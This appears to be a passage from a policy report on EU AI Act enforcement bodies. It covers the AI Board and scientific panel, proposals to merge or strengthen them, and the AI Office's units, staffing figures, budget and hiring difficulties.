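The Board is more independent of the Commission because national governments choose its members. But it cannot make the Office open a case or keep one open, and it depends on the Office for its secretariat. A stronger Board would not necessarily lead to stricter enforcement either, since governments may want to protect their own AI developers.

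Requiring the Office to give the panel and the Board written reasons whenever it closes an alert would be a modest improvement. The Commission could add this requirement to its own rules on the panel without amending the AI Act. The Office would still make the decision, but it would be harder for it to ignore a warning.

### Proposals to merge or strengthen the bodies

Novelli and colleagues argued in 2024 that the forum and the panel overlap and should become one body. They were concerned that the panel's expertise would reach the Board only indirectly, through an Office that has no vote there. They also doubted that general-purpose models require fundamentally different knowledge from other AI systems. A single body could consider technical and social questions together, with subcommittees for specialised work. They suggested clearer roles and a joint annual report if a merger proved impossible.

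The main objection to a merger is that the panel must be independent of AI providers, while the forum exists partly to represent industry. Novelli and colleagues themselves describe the forum as essentially "an institutionalised form of lobbying". In a merged body, a company's representative could vote on an alert about that company's model. Legislators could prevent this by reserving alerts and confidential documents for a subcommittee of independent experts, but that would largely recreate the present panel. The joint report would avoid this problem, and panel members could present their findings to the Board directly.

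The proposal to strengthen the Board is more persuasive. Novelli and colleagues point out that the European Data Protection Board can issue binding decisions in disputes between national privacy authorities, which has mattered in cases about large technology companies based in Ireland. The AI Board has no such power. They fear that some governments will interpret the Act in their own way, and that a government with weak democratic controls could use facial recognition to suppress protest.

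The July 2026 amendments make part of this argument less urgent because they put many of the largest companies' AI systems under the Office, so a single national authority has less opportunity to hold up cases against them. The concern about police surveillance remains, because police systems stay under national supervision. But the AI Board may be the wrong body to deal with it. Its members represent governments, whereas the data protection board consists mainly of the heads of independent authorities. Governments may be reluctant to condemn each other's police, especially if they want to use similar technology.

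Novelli and colleagues also propose an AI Coordination Hub, where the new bodies would meet existing ones such as the European Data Protection Board and the European Medicines Agency and make decisions together. They cite Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which other national data protection authorities did not follow. A hub might reveal such disagreements earlier, but it would add another body to a system that Novelli and colleagues consider too complex. It could also blur responsibility, since each authority would still have to defend its own decisions in court. Their alternative, strengthening the existing network of EU agencies, would be easier to try first.

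## How was the Office organised in May 2024, and does it have enough staff?

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CNECT with a director, six units and two advisers. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The Commission considers this enough for the Office's original duties and has proposed 38 more posts for supervising AI systems such as chatbots. Critics in the European Parliament and research groups think the Office was too small even before it took on that work.

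### The units and their heads

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that it would turn DG CNECT's Directorate A, which dealt with AI and digital industry, into the AI Office. Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who had run the directorate, became head of the Office. She had expected formal approval to take longer, but the new structure took effect on 16 June, according to Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*.

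The Office began with five units, two of which enforce the AI Act. The Regulation and Compliance unit helps national authorities apply the Act consistently and works on investigations and penalties. The AI Safety unit identifies the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, looks for ways to reduce those risks, and develops tests for the models.

The other three units mainly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development. AI for Societal Good works with international partners on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination carries out the EU's AI strategy and monitors investment. It also supports regulatory sandboxes and AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, according to *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* by the law firm Soulier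 Avocats.

The Commission chose Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CNECT, to head Regulation and Compliance. Cécile Huet took over the robotics unit, Martin Bailey the societal unit and Małgorzata Nikowska the innovation unit. Two senior posts, head of AI Safety and Lead Scientific Adviser, remained vacant, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Lead Scientific Adviser is one of two advisers who work alongside the units, and the other advises on international affairs.

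An internal source told Agence Europe to expect no announcement on either post before the summer. Applications for the scientific post closed only in December 2024. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Commission had filled neither post by September 2025, when the rules on general-purpose models already applied. The Commission announced on 3 August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. He supports the Office's work on testing and evaluating models, and on innovation and the adoption of AI.

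The Office had therefore gone about two years without a Lead Scientific Adviser, including the whole period in which it organised the drafting of the Code of Practice. By then it had its own scientists, but nobody in the senior post the Commission had created to guide them.

The Commission has since added a unit for AI in health and life sciences, which is listed on its web page *European AI Office* (updated after May 2026). Four of the six units now mainly promote AI.

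### Where the staff and money come from

Article 8 of the Decision created no new posts for officials, the EU's permanent civil servants. DG CNECT had to use officials who already worked on AI or move them from its other teams, unless the Commission gave it more in the yearly allocation of staff. The Commission paid for external staff, who work on temporary contracts, by moving money within the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology in the EU. The Office's operational spending comes from the part of the programme meant for AI.

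These rules immediately supplied the Office with lawyers and policy officials, but few career officials know how to test a large language model for dangerous capabilities. The Office had to recruit outsiders for that work, and Article 8 funded them only as external staff.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises jobs for about 40 contract staff, who would join the enforcement teams during 2027. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years in total. A specialist who joins in 2027 would therefore have to leave the post by 2033 at the latest, taking with them what they had learned about the providers.

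Contract staff are also cheaper than officials. In the financial statement published with its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the Commission budgets €4.858 million for 48 external staff and €0.94 million for five officials in 2027. That is about €101,000 for each external employee and €188,000 for each official.

### What the staff figures count

Staff figures differ mainly because some cover the whole Office and others a single unit. One figure comes from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who answered a question from the Polish member of Parliament Piotr Müller before the enforcement powers took effect. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

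| Date | Staff | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the Office, with about 80 people still to recruit | Kroet |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office, including over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | Whole Office, including 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety | Soares |

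The Office thus needed well over a year to reach the size announced in May 2024. In September 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 it was still about 15 short of that target. The Commission's web page still gave "more than 125" after May 2026, but that number was probably out of date.

In July 2026 the two enforcement units together had 72 people, just under half of the Office's staff. The other 73 worked in the remaining four units or for the Office's leadership. Some of them helped indirectly with enforcement, but their units mainly worked on research funding, innovation and policy.

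Two lower figures appeared just before the enforcement powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Both figures are close to the size of a single unit. Stan's description fits the AI Safety unit, and Touzet probably counted only one unit too. Including the lawyers and case handlers in the other unit roughly doubles the total.

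### The 38 extra posts

The Commission estimated in its financial statement that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new duty to supervise certain AI systems. It planned to move 15 people from other work in the Office and add 38. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published shortly before the proposal came out, described all 53 as additional hires.

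If all 38 joined the two enforcement units, the units would grow from 72 to 110 people. The Office would then have 183 staff, and the two units' share would rise from 50% to 60%. The Commission probably intends something close to this, since its call for about 40 contract staff is mainly for those units. It wants technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and people to run the case work, who would investigate suspected infringements in mixed teams.

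The increase is smaller than it looks, because the posts come with new work. The 38 people are supposed to supervise chatbots and other systems, handle complaints about them and examine their documentation. They would add little to the supervision of the underlying models, except where evidence from one investigation is useful in another. The 15 people the Office moves to the new tasks have to give up some of their present work. The Commission wrote that its staff was "currently fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act.

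The extra posts all depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. It expected the new tasks to cost about €11.9 million over 2026 and 2027, and planned to fund them from within the Digital Europe Programme. The money for 2027 would come from the programme's AI budget, so the Commission would pay for supervisors with money it could otherwise spend on developing and spreading AI.

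The Digital Services Act avoids this conflict by letting the Commission charge very large platforms an annual fee to cover their supervision. The plan for the AI Office's new posts includes no such fee. Charging the largest model providers would be a sensible alternative, although it would require legislation and give the American government another reason to complain about EU rules.

### Why hiring has been slow

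Pay is only one of the reasons the Office has difficulty hiring. In 2025 it advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year, and the EU's fixed pay scales leave the Office little room to raise an offer.

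Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In the 2026 call, for example, applicants had to register in a central database and separately express interest by 8 September. Those DG CNECT selects may then have to sit a computer-based test and attend an interview, and passing does not guarantee a job.

Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's specialists. Many of the Europeans who qualify already work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris, and would have to move to Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU recruitment, said there was also an unwritten political wish to balance nationalities among the staff.

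The Office has still attracted some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and early members of the AI Safety unit came from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Virkkunen told Müller that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But at least two people had left the Office for the British institute by September 2025. In a unit of about 40, a few departures can remove most of the expertise on one subject, such as biological risks.

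### How many people does the Office need?

The highest estimate comes from Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament. In December 2024 he wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, nearly three times as many as they had in July 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Voss has since said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

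Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who cites the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at the number, so it is unclear whether 160 is a minimum for doing the job or a target for doing it well. Even with all 38 extra posts, the two enforcement units would have 110 people, at least 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommended, and they would supervise AI systems as well as models.

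SaferAI concludes instead that, because of the staff shortage, the Office should concentrate on a few providers. This is good advice for models, because the most serious risks come from a handful of companies and evaluating a model thoroughly takes more expertise than checking paperwork. But the Office also has to deal with complaints about chatbots, requests from national authorities and missing summaries of training data.

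The Commission has told its critics that the Office has qualified people and can call on others. Virkkunen pointed to support from the cybersecurity agency ENISA. Under Article 5 of the Decision, the Office also works on model testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre, and it can call on the scientific panel. This help is most useful for technical tests, but the Office's own staff still have to decide what to test, keep the case file and defend the result against a provider's lawyers.

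During the talks on the 2026 amendments, members of the European Parliament sought a firmer commitment on resources, proposing that the Office should have adequate staff, money and technical means, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament and the Council kept the idea in recital 29 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they also ask for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. A recital creates no obligation by itself, and this one does not affect the EU's budget negotiations.

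The Commission's plans do not match the request for permanent staff. All 38 additional posts in its financial statement are for external staff, and it advertised the 2027 jobs on one-year contracts in the month the Regulation was adopted. Temporary staff suit some specialised technical work, because AI skills go out of date quickly, but they are less suitable for investigations that may last several years and then go to court.

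### Comparison with other regulators

The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act is the closest comparison inside the EU. Christoph writes that it had more staff than the AI Office, including people with years of experience in competition cases. The platforms' annual fees also give it more dependable funding.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The institute can pay above the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

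The British institute's technical staff was more than twice the size of the AI Safety unit, which does similar work, even though the EU unit also has to produce evidence that can support a fine. This is a better comparison than the institute's total staff, which is a poor guide to how many people the AI Office needs because the institute has no AI law to enforce.

The shortage is likely to matter most if the Commission soon opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. 72 people can manage to read the companies' replies, but running two contested cases while evaluating models and taking on responsibility for chatbots would be much harder. Most of the new recruits would arrive only after the cases had begun.
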